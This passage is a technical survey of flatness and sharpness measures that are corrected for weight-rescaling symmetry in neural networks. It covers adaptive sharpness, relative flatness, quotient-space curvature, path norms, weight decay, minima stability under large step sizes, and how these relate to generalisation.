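The rescaled networks were still underconfident, but much less so. Three ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 did not improve, because their last layers were already close to the standard form. Pal and Rai's method does not cover networks with normalisation layers, so they applied the approximation only to the last layer of these ResNets. The method also requires ReLU or a similar activation function that allows rescaling.

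## Flatness measures corrected for rescaling

Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make a minimum sharper without changing the function, so later researchers designed flatness measures that compensate for the size of the weights. Three of these are adaptive sharpness, relative flatness and curvature on the quotient space. Each stays the same when a ReLU neuron is rescaled. In several tests, the corrected measures correlate more strongly with generalisation than earlier ones did, but the sign of the correlation varies between tasks.

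### Adaptive sharpness

Plain sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a ball of fixed radius. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, replace the ball with a region that grows and shrinks with the weights. Adaptive sharpness is the largest value of

L(θ + ε) − L(θ) over all ε with (ε₁/θ₁)² + … + (εₙ/θₙ)² ≤ ρ².

Adaptive sharpness, the worst-case counterpart of relative noise, measures the worst loss when each weight can change in proportion to its size. A weight of 10 can change ten times as much as a weight of 1. Rescaling multiplies each weight and its allowed changes by the same factor, so the regions around the original and rescaled networks contain the same functions and have the same worst loss.

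The two-weight network with target 2 has equivalent minima at (1, 2) and (0.1, 20). Plain sharpness with a radius of 0.1 is about 0.026 at the first and 2 at the second, while adaptive sharpness with ρ = 0.1 is 0.043 at both. For small ρ, adaptive sharpness at a minimum is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries |θᵢ|Hᵢⱼ|θⱼ|. This eigenvalue is 8 at both points.

Adaptive sharpness is unchanged by any symmetry that multiplies individual weights by fixed factors. These symmetries include ReLU rescaling, scaling the weights before a normalisation layer, and moving a scale factor between query and key matrices. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes another for activation functions with σ(cz) = cᵖσ(z), in which the outgoing weight is divided by cᵖ. Reordering neurons also leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged.

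Rotations change adaptive sharpness. For example, suppose a model's output is the dot product u·v of two trainable vectors, with u = v = (1, 0) and a target of 1. The largest eigenvalue of the scaled matrix is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45° preserves the output but lowers this eigenvalue to 1. Plain sharpness is the same at both points.

Shifts cause a similar problem. Adding one number to all output biases before a softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the size of the biases, which changes the region. Kwon and colleagues point out that using a constant scale for biases fixes this. In a hidden ReLU layer, however, a constant scale would make the measure depend on rescaling again, because the biases must grow with the incoming weights.

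For convolutional networks, Kwon and colleagues also propose scaling the allowed change in each weight to the norm of its whole filter. This cancels a rescaling only when the factor multiplies whole filters. Rescaling a channel also changes one part of every filter in the next layer, so the method does not fully cancel it, contrary to their claim. If a filter in that next layer has weights (1, 1) and the first shrinks to 0.1, the filter's norm falls from 1.41 to about 1, so the allowed change to the first weight falls by about 29%, when it should fall by 90%.

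Kwon and colleagues compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that rank in the same order on two quantities, minus the share that rank in opposite orders. They trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout. The correlation with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training performance, was 0.174 for plain sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, it was −0.297 for plain sharpness and 0.534 for adaptive sharpness. This fits the earlier finding that weight decay changes plain sharpness by changing the size of the weights.

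Kwon and colleagues also built a training method on adaptive sharpness. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) finds approximately the point with the highest loss in a small ball around the weights, then uses the gradient there to update the original weights. Their version, ASAM, searches the scaled region instead, and it improved results in image classification and translation. Rescaling the weights no longer changes the perturbed function at which the gradient is computed. But ASAM then takes an ordinary gradient step, so training still depends on the scale of the weights.

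### Relative flatness

Relative flatness multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights instead of changing the search region. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define it for one weight matrix W at a time:

κ(W) = Σ (wₛ·wₜ) Tr(Hₛₜ), summed over all pairs of rows s and t.

Here wₛ is row s of W, the incoming weights of neuron s, and Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives with respect to rows s and t. A large κ means a sharp minimum, despite the name. Rescaling neuron s by cₛ multiplies wₛ·wₜ by cₛcₜ and divides Hₛₜ by cₛcₜ, so every term stays the same. In the two-weight network, κ is w²a² = 4 for either layer, at both (1, 2) and (0.1, 20).

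The cancellation fails if the rescaled neurons are the inputs to W. Suppose two neurons each output 1 and have outgoing weights (1, 1), and the loss is half the squared error. For the outgoing weights, κ is 2 × 2 = 4. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 changes its output to 10 and its outgoing weight to 0.1, which raises κ to 1.01 × 101 = 102.01. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first rescaling each input neuron according to how much its output varies over the training data. The factor must be the standard deviation for the rescaling to cancel, although they write that it is the variance.

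Relative flatness is also unchanged by some rotations. When two matrices are multiplied directly, as in M₂M₁, replacing M₁ by GM₁ and M₂ by M₂G⁻¹ leaves κ(M₁) unchanged for every invertible G, but leaves κ(M₂) unchanged for rotations and not for every invertible G. The larger limitation is that κ describes a single layer, so its value depends on which layer the researcher chooses.

Petzka and colleagues derive the measure from an identity. If φ(x) is the vector of features that enters W and A is a small matrix, then

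W(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (W + WA)φ(x).

Changing the features therefore has the same effect as changing the weights. If κ is small, the loss rises little when a training example's features change slightly and its label stays the same. This limits the generalisation gap if new examples lie close to the training examples in feature space and nearby examples have the same label.

The condition on labels matters in practice. In a synthetic experiment, Petzka and colleagues varied the distance between two classes and drew 100 datasets at each distance. Relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap only when the classes were well separated.

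In a second experiment, Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, to 110 different minima on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the trace of the Hessian, the norm of the weights and a PAC-Bayes measure did. The Fisher–Rao norm had the weakest correlation even though rescaling does not affect it, so invariance to rescaling is not enough to make a measure predictive.

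### Curvature on the quotient space

The quotient space contains one point for each orbit, so only movement between orbits changes the point. To measure curvature there, we need a metric that gives corresponding steps from equivalent networks the same length. This is the condition G(Tθ) = T⁻ᵀG(θ)T⁻¹ from the discussion of coordinates.

The condition allows more than one metric. For a step (δw, δa) in the two-weight network, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, use two squared lengths:

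(δw/w)² + (δa/a)² and a²δw² + w²δa².

Rescaling leaves both metrics unchanged. Under either metric, moving perpendicular to the orbit changes both weights by the same percentage (δw/w = δa/a). Continuing in such a direction without turning traces a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in the loss along these geodesics when their initial velocity has length at most ρ. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.046 under the first metric and 0.010 under the second, at both (1, 2) and (0.1, 20).

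The table compares the measures for small steps. The last column shows a network that computes a different function and fits a target of 4.

| Measure | (1, 2) | (0.1, 20) | (1, 4), target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 5 | 400.01 | 17 |
| Largest eigenvalue with adaptive scaling | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Relative flatness, either layer | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Quotient curvature, first metric | 8 | 8 | 32 |
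| Quotient curvature, second metric | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each of the four corrected measures gives the two equivalent networks the same value, but only some of them rate the third network as sharper. Removing the rescaling symmetry does not determine how to compare the sharpness of networks that compute different functions.

A quotient can remove any continuous symmetry that the researcher builds into it, and permutations don't affect curvature at a single point. The quotient is difficult to construct where the dimension of the orbits changes, for example at a neuron whose weights are all zero. According to da Silva and colleagues, Rangamani and colleagues had already measured worst-case flatness in 2019 on a quotient that removes rescaling symmetry.

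### The 2023 test on transformers

Most of the evidence for adaptive sharpness came from small image datasets. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested the measure on larger models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They looked for a strong correlation between adaptive sharpness and generalisation, and for a weaker pattern in which the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

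Their main measure let each weight change by at most a fixed fraction of its size, found the largest rise in loss for each group of 256 training examples, and averaged these rises over the groups. They searched for the worst change with Auto-PGD, a form of gradient ascent that needs no tuning, usually for 20 steps. They computed the measure both with the classifier's raw scores and with the scores divided by their standard deviation. The division corrects for the scale of the scores. Doubling all scores is not a weight symmetry, because it changes the probabilities while keeping the predicted classes, but it can push the sharpness towards zero in a classifier that already fits every example.

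The tests covered three groups of large models:

- The first group contained 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness had little correlation with test error, or a negative one.
- The second contained 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the versions with the lowest ImageNet error.
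- The third contained 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seed. No correlation with test error exceeded 0.04, even on the HANS test sentences, where the models' errors differed widely.

Sharper versions of CLIP consistently did better on shifted data, such as sketches and artistic renderings of the ImageNet classes. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. Higher learning rates gave flatter models, but they also caused larger changes to the features CLIP had learned in pretraining on a much larger and more varied dataset. In networks trained from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalisation. Sharpness can therefore vary with the learning rate in the same way in both cases but have opposite relations to test error.

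They then returned to CIFAR-10 to check whether the weak results came from the large datasets or from models that did not fully fit their training data. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers, kept only those with at most 1% training error, and compared 12 definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all ResNets, the correlations they highlight were only 0.30 and −0.36. For the transformers, the correlation was −0.68 with raw scores, and some models with similar test errors differed in sharpness by a factor of ten.

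The best measure can depend on the data, even in a small model such as a diagonal linear network, which predicts x·β, where each βᵢ is a product uᵢvᵢ. With standardised inputs, average adaptive sharpness at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the βᵢ², and worst-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the largest βᵢ². Andriushchenko and colleagues give a different scaling that turns the average into the sum of the |βᵢ|. This sum is low for sparse solutions, in which most entries are zero, so it is a good guide if the true β is sparse. Worst-case adaptive sharpness is a better guide if the true β is spread over many entries.

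### The larger symmetry group of attention

Da Silva and colleagues argue that these correlations were weak because adaptive sharpness corrects for only part of a transformer's symmetry. In a single-head attention layer without rotary position embedding, one invertible matrix can be inserted between the queries and keys, and another between the values and outputs. If the layer's weight matrices are all d × d, this symmetry accounts for 2d² of the 4d² weight dimensions. Adaptive sharpness removes only the part that scales each coordinate separately.

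They therefore extend the two metrics to matrices. If a block depends only on GHᵀ, the first squared length of a step (δG, δH) is

Tr[(GᵀG)⁻¹δGᵀδG + (HᵀH)⁻¹δHᵀδH].

The second metric replaces (GᵀG)⁻¹ with HᵀH and (HᵀH)⁻¹ with GᵀG. For any invertible A, replacing G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ does not change length under either metric. The first metric requires matrices of full rank, so da Silva and colleagues add a small constant in practice. The geodesics have no known formula, so they approximate each one with a straight line plus a second-order correction. They use adaptive sharpness for the layers with simpler symmetries.

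The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the generalisation gap. The transformers come from the collections that Andriushchenko and colleagues used.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first metric | Geodesic, second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks, sparse regression | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

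Geodesic sharpness gave a stronger correlation in all three cases, but the sign varied. The sharpest CLIP models had the smallest generalisation gaps, while among the BERT models the flattest had the smallest gaps. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure's use for prediction until someone can explain the sign.

The studies also differ in that Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly report test error, while da Silva and colleagues report the gap between test and training error. For the CLIP models, even adaptive sharpness has a correlation of −0.41 with this gap, so the new geometry explains only part of the contrast between the studies.

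Using the gap might also explain the negative sign. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that not all of their ImageNet models reached a minimum of the training loss, and that away from a minimum the gradient dominates worst-case sharpness at small radii. A model that fits its training data less well may have both a larger gradient and a smaller gap, so it would look sharp and appear to generalise well even if its test error were no better.

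### A bound based on quotient flatness

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for corrected flatness. Its measure, F, is the trace of the loss's Hessian on the quotient space. When the loss is half the squared error and a single-output network fits every training example exactly, F is the average squared length of the output's gradient on the quotient space. The terms containing the network's second derivatives vanish because every error is zero.

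Miyagawa proves that a small F limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the training inputs. This gives the bound

expected squared error ≤ 2νr²(KF + S²) + 4M²δ.

In this bound, r is the radius of a neighbourhood around each training input, and δ is the share of new inputs outside all neighbourhoods. ν bounds how unevenly the new inputs fall among the neighbourhoods, S bounds the slope of the true function, and M bounds the size of both functions' outputs. K depends on the training inputs, the first-layer weights and the metric. The network must also be linear, up to a constant, within each neighbourhood. Real high-dimensional data may need large neighbourhoods, which make the bound weak.

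Under another theorem, F is at most 2B/η at a minimum where stochastic gradient descent on the quotient space is stable, with batch size B and learning rate η. The theorem does not directly cover ordinary gradient descent, which takes its steps in weight space, where equivalent networks can move to different functions. It may still help explain why training finds flat solutions.

The experiments used two-layer ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. Of 32 runs, 28 fitted the data, and all 28 satisfied the generalisation bound. The new inputs were chosen to lie within 0.15 of the training inputs, so the experiments do not show that the covering condition holds for real data. In a representative run, F increased while the training loss fell, so the network became sharper as it learned the function.

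Miyagawa builds partly on a 2022 study by Pittorino and colleagues, who removed the symmetries numerically. They normalised the hidden neurons, aligned networks that differed by a permutation, and examined flat regions and the geodesic paths between networks. Miyagawa takes their results to suggest that the structure of these regions can be seen only once the symmetries are removed. Miyagawa's theory does not yet cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and Miyagawa acknowledges that evidence from deep networks is missing.

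### Wrong measure or wrong explanation

Better corrections have often strengthened the correlation, which suggests that some earlier studies measured flatness badly. Kwon and colleagues compared plain and adaptive sharpness on the same networks, so the increase from 0.174 to 0.636 is hard to explain otherwise. For the BERT models, the increase from 0.06 to 0.38 similarly suggests that adaptive sharpness was an incomplete correction.

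A better measure shows more clearly that sharper CLIP models have smaller generalisation gaps. This should not happen if flatness itself improved generalisation, so mismeasurement does not explain why the correlation between sharpness and generalisation changes sign. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that sharpness can reflect the complexity of the function a network learns. A task that needs a more complex function could then have good solutions that are sharp.

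The simple models support this view. In the table of two-weight networks, three of the four corrected measures quadruple when the target doubles, although both networks fit their data perfectly. Petzka and colleagues show that in linear regression with squared error, relative flatness is the squared norm of the weights times a constant. The diagonal networks may also explain the negative sign. Worst-case adaptive sharpness depends on the largest entry of β, and a sparse solution often has larger entries than one that spreads the same prediction over many entries. The sharper solution can therefore be the better one when the true β is sparse. Miyagawa's bound also depends on a property of the function, since flatness helps there only by limiting the function's response to changes in its inputs.

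Networks that compute the same function can still differ in corrected flatness if they lie on different orbits. For small weight changes, Wang's trained network with one active neuron has eight times the average adaptive sharpness of the equivalent network with eight identical neurons, but the relative flatness of the first layer is the same in both.

Since networks that compute the same function have the same test error, flatness can affect generalisation only by influencing which function training finds. A decisive test would therefore change flatness during training and hold everything else fixed. Researchers could train identical copies of one network on the same data, in the same order and at the same learning rate, but penalise corrected sharpness more strongly in some copies than in others. They would then compare test errors at the same training loss and scale of the output scores.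 Repeating this on several tasks would show whether the effect has the same sign in each.

Researchers would also need to compare networks whose functions are about equally complex, as measured by their response to input changes or by Zhang and colleagues' log P(f). If flatness no longer predicted test error among these networks, the earlier correlation between flatness and test error would have come from the functions' complexity. ASAM is the closest experiment so far, since it is designed to find flatter solutions. But it also changes the gradient at every step, so something other than the final network's flatness could explain its better results.

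## The smallest norm and the flattest point among equivalent networks

A score computed from the weights describes a network's function only if all equivalent networks get the same score. The sum of squared weights and the largest Hessian eigenvalue fail this requirement, because rescaling changes them. Their minimum over all equivalent networks meets it. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, define the complexity of a function f in this way. If α(w) measures the size of the weights w, then

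α(f) = the smallest α(w) among all weights w that compute f.

For any network that computes f, the sum of its squared weights is an upper limit on α(f), the smallest such sum among all networks that compute f. If a trained network's squared weights add up to 5, α(f) is at most 5. If they add up to 400, α(f) could still be 5 or less, so a large sum doesn't show that α(f) is large.

The minimum over a rescaling orbit is easier to find than the minimum over all equivalent networks, but it can be larger. For example, the neurons ReLU(x) and −ReLU(x) sum to zero. Rescaling cannot bring their sum of squared weights below 4, although a network with all weights at zero computes the same function.

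### The smallest sum of squared weights

Rescaling a neuron by c changes its sum of squared weights to

a²/c² + c²‖w‖².

The product of the two terms is always a²‖w‖², so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at c² = |a|/‖w‖, where the imbalance is zero and the sum is 2|a|‖w‖. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each neuron has its own factor, so the smallest sum on the orbit is

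2(|a₁|‖w₁‖ + … + |aₕ|‖wₕ‖).

For a neuron with input weights w = (w₁, …, w_d) and output weight a, the quantity |a|‖w‖ is a path norm. It is the square root of the sum of the squares of aw₁, …, aw_d, the products of the weights along the neuron's paths.

More generally, a path norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values of all path products, each raised to the power p. It is also a minimum over an orbit. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, consider the largest norm of any neuron's incoming weights. For a network with one output, the minimum of this quantity over all rescalings, raised to the power of the number of layers, equals the path norm. In the two-weight network with wa = 2, the best rescaling makes both weights √2, and the square of √2 is the path product, 2. A single forward pass can compute a path norm, even though the number of paths grows exponentially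 with depth.

The choice of p matters when a network can contain copies of a neuron. Wang's two trained networks compute the same function, one with eight identical neurons of strength 1/8 and the other with one neuron of strength 1. The strengths add up to 1 in both, but with p = 2 and all paths in one sum, the path norm is 0.35 for the first network and 1 for the second. Splitting every neuron into H equal copies divides this norm by √H, so with unlimited width it can be made arbitrarily small for every function. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro prove that in networks with more than two layers, limiting a path norm with p above 1 cannot guarantee generalisation unless the width is also limited. The minimum of a norm over equivalent networks can therefore be useless as a measure of a function's simplicity, even though it depends only on the function.

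The path norm is also the same whether a network computes a feature once and reuses it or computes it separately for each use. If two neurons take input from the same earlier neuron, giving each its own copy of that neuron leaves every path product unchanged.

### What weight decay penalises

Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. At a minimum of this total, every ReLU neuron must be balanced, because otherwise a small rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the loss. For a network with one hidden layer, the penalty is then

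λ(|a₁|‖w₁‖ + … + |aₕ|‖wₕ‖).

Neyshabur and colleagues show that this is equivalent to fixing the norm of each neuron's incoming weights at 1 and penalising the absolute values of the outgoing weights. This penalty tends to set many weights exactly to zero. If training changed only the outgoing weights, weight decay would instead penalise their squares, which favours spreading a contribution over many neurons. For example, the squares of eight outgoing weights of 1/8 sum to 1/8, compared with 1 for a single outgoing weight of 1.

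Until the neurons are balanced, part of the penalty on squared weights comes from how the weights are scaled rather than from the function the network computes. Both of Wang's trained networks have a sum of squared weights of about 256, although rescaling could reduce it to 2 without changing the function.

In deeper networks, the penalty depends less on the size of the output. If d layers have squared norms N₁, …, N_d and each layer has a single rescaling factor, the smallest possible sum of squared norms is d(N₁N₂…N_d)^(1/d). Doubling the last layer doubles the output and multiplies this sum by 4^(1/d), which is 2 for two layers and about 1.15 for ten. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that limiting the total norm allows guarantees that do not depend on width but unavoidably worsen exponentially with depth.

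### Total change in slope for one-dimensional inputs

When the input is a single number, the smallest norm has a simple meaning. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, derive it for networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. They leave the biases out of the penalty and define the cost as half the sum of the other squared weights, so the smallest cost of a neuron is |a||w|. They prove that the smallest cost of a function f is the larger of

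∫|f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|.

For a piecewise linear function, the integral is the total change in slope, with every change counted as positive. The other quantity is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the two ends.

Each neuron changes the slope of f by |a||w| at one point, so the total of |a||w| over all neurons is at least the total change in slope. A neuron that switches on to the right adds a|w| to the sum of f's slopes at the far left and far right, and one that switches on to the left subtracts a|w|, so the total is also at least the absolute value of that sum. Savarese and colleagues show that the total can equal the larger of these two lower limits. The table gives three examples.

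| Function | Total change in slope | Sum of end slopes | Smallest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value of x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The straight line f(x) = x costs something because it needs two neurons, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Functions with different numbers of bends can have the same weight decay penalty. For example, connecting the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, so the total change in slope is 2. The function 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) passes through the same points with the same total change, but it bends only once. Both have the smallest possible penalty. Savarese and colleagues prove that connecting the points with straight lines always gives the smallest penalty of any exact fit to a dataset, if the slopes outside the data are chosen suitably. They trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons on ten points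 with very weak weight decay, and both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 but learned different functions.

This result depends on leaving the biases out of the penalty. With the biases included, a neuron's smallest penalty is |a|√(w² + b²), so a change in slope of size s at position t has a penalty of s√(1 + t²). Bends far from zero are then penalized more, and moving the origin of the input changes the penalty. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) studies the smallest penalty for inputs with several dimensions, where each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane instead of at a point.

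### The flattest network for a function

The same inequality gives a lower limit on sharpness. In the two-weight network with target y, the smallest trace of the Hessian at a minimum is 2|y|, which is 4 when the target is 2. This smallest value depends only on the function, whereas the trace at a given minimum also depends on the scale of the weights.

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, prove a similar limit for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs. They assume that the network fits every training example exactly, that its loss is half the mean squared error, and that no bend falls on a training input. The Hessian is then the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average ∇f.

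Each neuron contributes to this average. Suppose a neuron with w > 0 switches on at t = −b/w, a share p of the training inputs lies above t, and the mean of those inputs is m. The average derivatives of the output are then

- pw(m − t) with respect to a,
- pam with respect to w,
- pa with respect to b.

The sum of their squares is p²[w²(m − t)² + a²(1 + m²)]. Rescaling trades one term against the other, so the sum is never smaller than 2|a|w g(t), where

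g(t) = p²(m − t)√(1 + m²).

Neurons that switch on to the left have a corresponding formula based on the inputs below t. The function does not reveal which way each neuron faces, so Mulayoff and colleagues use the smaller of the two values as g(t). The output bias adds 1, because its derivative is 1 for every example. Together these give

largest eigenvalue ≥ 1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx

for every network that computes f. The integral is again a total change in slope, but each change now has a weight g that depends on its position in the data. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, describe this type of quantity as a weighted path norm.

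### The step size as a limit on sharpness

Gradient descent cannot converge stably to a minimum that is too sharp for its step size η. Close to a minimum, each step multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step moves the weights to the other side of the minimum and farther from it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 25, the factor is −1.5. The largest eigenvalue at a stable minimum is therefore at most 2/η.

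In the two-weight network, gradient descent with a step size of η = 0.1 is stable only at minima with a curvature of up to 20. The minimum at (1, 2) has a curvature of 5 and is stable, but the equivalent minimum at (0.1, 20) has a curvature of 400.01 and is not. For a target y, even the flattest minimum has a curvature of 2|y|, so no minimum is stable if |y| is greater than 1/η. At this step size, gradient descent can therefore settle at an output of 8 but not at an output of 12, whatever the scale of its starting weights.

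Mulayoff and colleagues combine the two limits. Since 1 + 2∫|f″|g is at most the largest eigenvalue, and a stable minimum has an eigenvalue of at most 2/η, the learned function must satisfy

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The condition also holds for stable minima of stochastic gradient descent. It does not depend on the starting weights or the number of neurons. In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network close to a minimum and then tripled the step size. The loss rose abruptly, and training ended at a different minimum, where the network computed a smoother function.

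The limit is strict near the centre of the data and weak near the edges. The table shows the largest change in slope the limit allows at a single point, for a large dataset spread evenly from −1 to 1.

| Position of the bend | g | Largest change, η = 0.5 | Largest change, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 10.7 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 0.0195 | 77 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 8,700 | 113,000 |

Outside the data, g is zero, so stability does not limit the function there. Weight decay that excludes the biases penalises a change in slope equally at every position.

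### Step size and noisy labels

Training on noisy data often stops before the network fits every label. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, extend the limit to this case. If all inputs lie between −M and M, with M at least 1, and the training loss is L, then

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + M√(2L).

The extra term covers the part of the Hessian that vanishes only when every error is zero.

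Qiao and colleagues use the limit to show that large steps prevent a network from memorising noise. They consider n evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise. With high probability, any function that fits all these labels has a weighted change in slope of order n². Gradient descent can therefore settle on such a function only if its step size is at most of order 1/n², however many neurons the network has.

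They also prove that stable solutions generalise in the interior of the data, where g is not close to zero. For evenly distributed inputs, the interior can be the middle two thirds of the range. The gap between training and test error there shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. If the network also fits the training labels at least as well as the true function does, its squared distance from that function shrinks as n^(−4/5), nearly the best possible rate. Kernel methods, which include networks in the lazy regime, cannot do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. A larger step size gives a smoother function, but if the step size is too large, no stable solution is close to the true function.

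These theorems describe the solutions where gradient descent can settle, but they don't show that it reaches one. Still, the limit often matters in practice. Qiao and colleagues cite evidence that the largest eigenvalue tends to rise during training to about 2/η and then stay near that value.

### Flat solutions in higher dimensions

With many input dimensions, the limit on sharpness is much less informative about generalisation. Liang and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If a neuron's boundary lies at distance t from the centre, its weight g is within constant factors of (1 − t)^(d+2). Moving the boundary from the centre to t = 0.5 divides this expression by 8 in one dimension and by 4,096 in ten.

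Most of the data also lie near the surface. In ten dimensions, half the volume of the unit ball is more than 0.93 from the centre. A neuron that activates only in a thin cap at the surface, on only a few examples, can have large weights while barely affecting the curvature, because the Hessian averages over all examples. The number of non-overlapping caps that fit on the surface grows exponentially with the dimension d, so a flat network can contain many of these neurons and fit the noise in each cap separately. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

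They prove that the worst gap between training and test error among flat solutions shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). With weight decay, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, in any number of dimensions. Halving the gap for flat solutions takes at least about 45 times as many examples in ten dimensions and 47 million times as many in fifty. Halving n^(−1/4), the rate with weight decay, takes 16 times as many. The gap for flat solutions still tends to zero as the dataset grows, so flatness implies generalisation here, but only with an impractical amount of data.

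One experiment used a network with 2,048 neurons and 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a step size η of 0.9 and no weight decay, the largest eigenvalue stayed near 2/η, or about 2.2, and each neuron was active on at most 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055.

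The theory covers only two-layer networks and evenly distributed inputs, so real data may leave less room for shattering. Depth can also matter. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) describes a function that a stable network with two hidden layers can compute exactly, but that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate well unless the step size goes to zero. The sharpness of the flattest equivalent network therefore depends on both the function and the architecture.

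### Volume and prior mass

We can also score a function by how much of weight space computes it, exactly or nearly. The region around a rescaling orbit has infinite ordinary volume, but its prior mass, the probability that a prior gives it, is at most 1.

For example, let both weights of the two-weight network have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The region with positive weights and wa between 1.9 and 2.1 has infinite area, but its prior mass is about 0.0036. The region contains the whole orbit wa = 2, so this mass is the same for every network on the orbit. But the prior density at a single point depends on the scale. It is e^197.5 times as high at (1, 2) as at (0.1, 20), so a code based on this density needs about 285 more bits to specify the second network to the same absolute precision. A code based on the region's total mass gives the function a description length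 of −log₂ 0.0036, or about 8.1 bits.

For outputs between 3.9 and 4.1, the prior mass is about 0.00036, or 11.5 bits. The mass around an output y falls slightly faster than e^(−|y|), and |y| is half the smallest sum of squared weights on the orbit. In this example, functions with a larger minimum norm therefore have less prior mass. The mass depends on the prior, but if the two weights have different prior variances, only the product of the variances matters.

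Zhang and colleagues' P(f) is this mass when the prior is the distribution of the initial weights. Rouchouse and colleagues show that random rescaling factors, which may depend on the weights, can lower the divergence in their noise-based bounds further than fixed factors. However, they have no general formula for the result.

### The order of the neurons

Permuting neurons also creates equivalent networks but usually does not affect which function has the higher score. A layer of n distinct neurons has n! possible orders, all of which give the same function, so listing the neurons in a particular order includes log₂(n!) bits that carry no information about the function. For 512 neurons, this is about 3,875 bits. If the layer has 784 inputs and 10 outputs and each weight takes 8 bits, the order accounts for about 0.1% of the total bits.

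A code can avoid these bits by always sorting the neurons, for example by their outgoing weights. The saving is the same for every network with 512 distinct neurons in that layer, so it does not change their ranking. But it affects comparisons between layers of different widths, because encoding the order of 256 neurons takes only 1,684 bits.

Duplicate neurons are an exception, because swapping two identical neurons does not give a new weight setting. If k of the n neurons are identical and the rest are distinct, there are n!/k! different orders. Eight identical neurons in a layer of 512 reduce the ordering information by about 15 bits. If all the neurons are identical, there is only one order, so the ordering information is zero.

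Duplicate neurons can also split their combined contribution in infinitely many ways, and a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero can have any incoming weights. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* therefore excludes such networks from its main theory.

This extra freedom does change the ranking by prior mass. Consider a network with two hidden neurons, a single input between −1 and 1, and independent Gaussian priors of equal variance. A neuron is off for every input if b ≤ −|w|, which has a probability of 1/4. A function that is zero up to its only bend needs one active neuron, and the weights must match two numbers, the position of the bend and the change in slope. The prior mass of networks that match this function to within a small error ε is therefore roughly proportional to ε². A function with two bends needs both neurons, and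 the weights must match four numbers, so its mass is roughly proportional to ε⁴. With ε = 0.01, the first function has 10,000 times as much mass, up to constant factors. A function with one bend can therefore have much more prior mass than a function with two, even if both have the same smallest norm, as in the example with four points.
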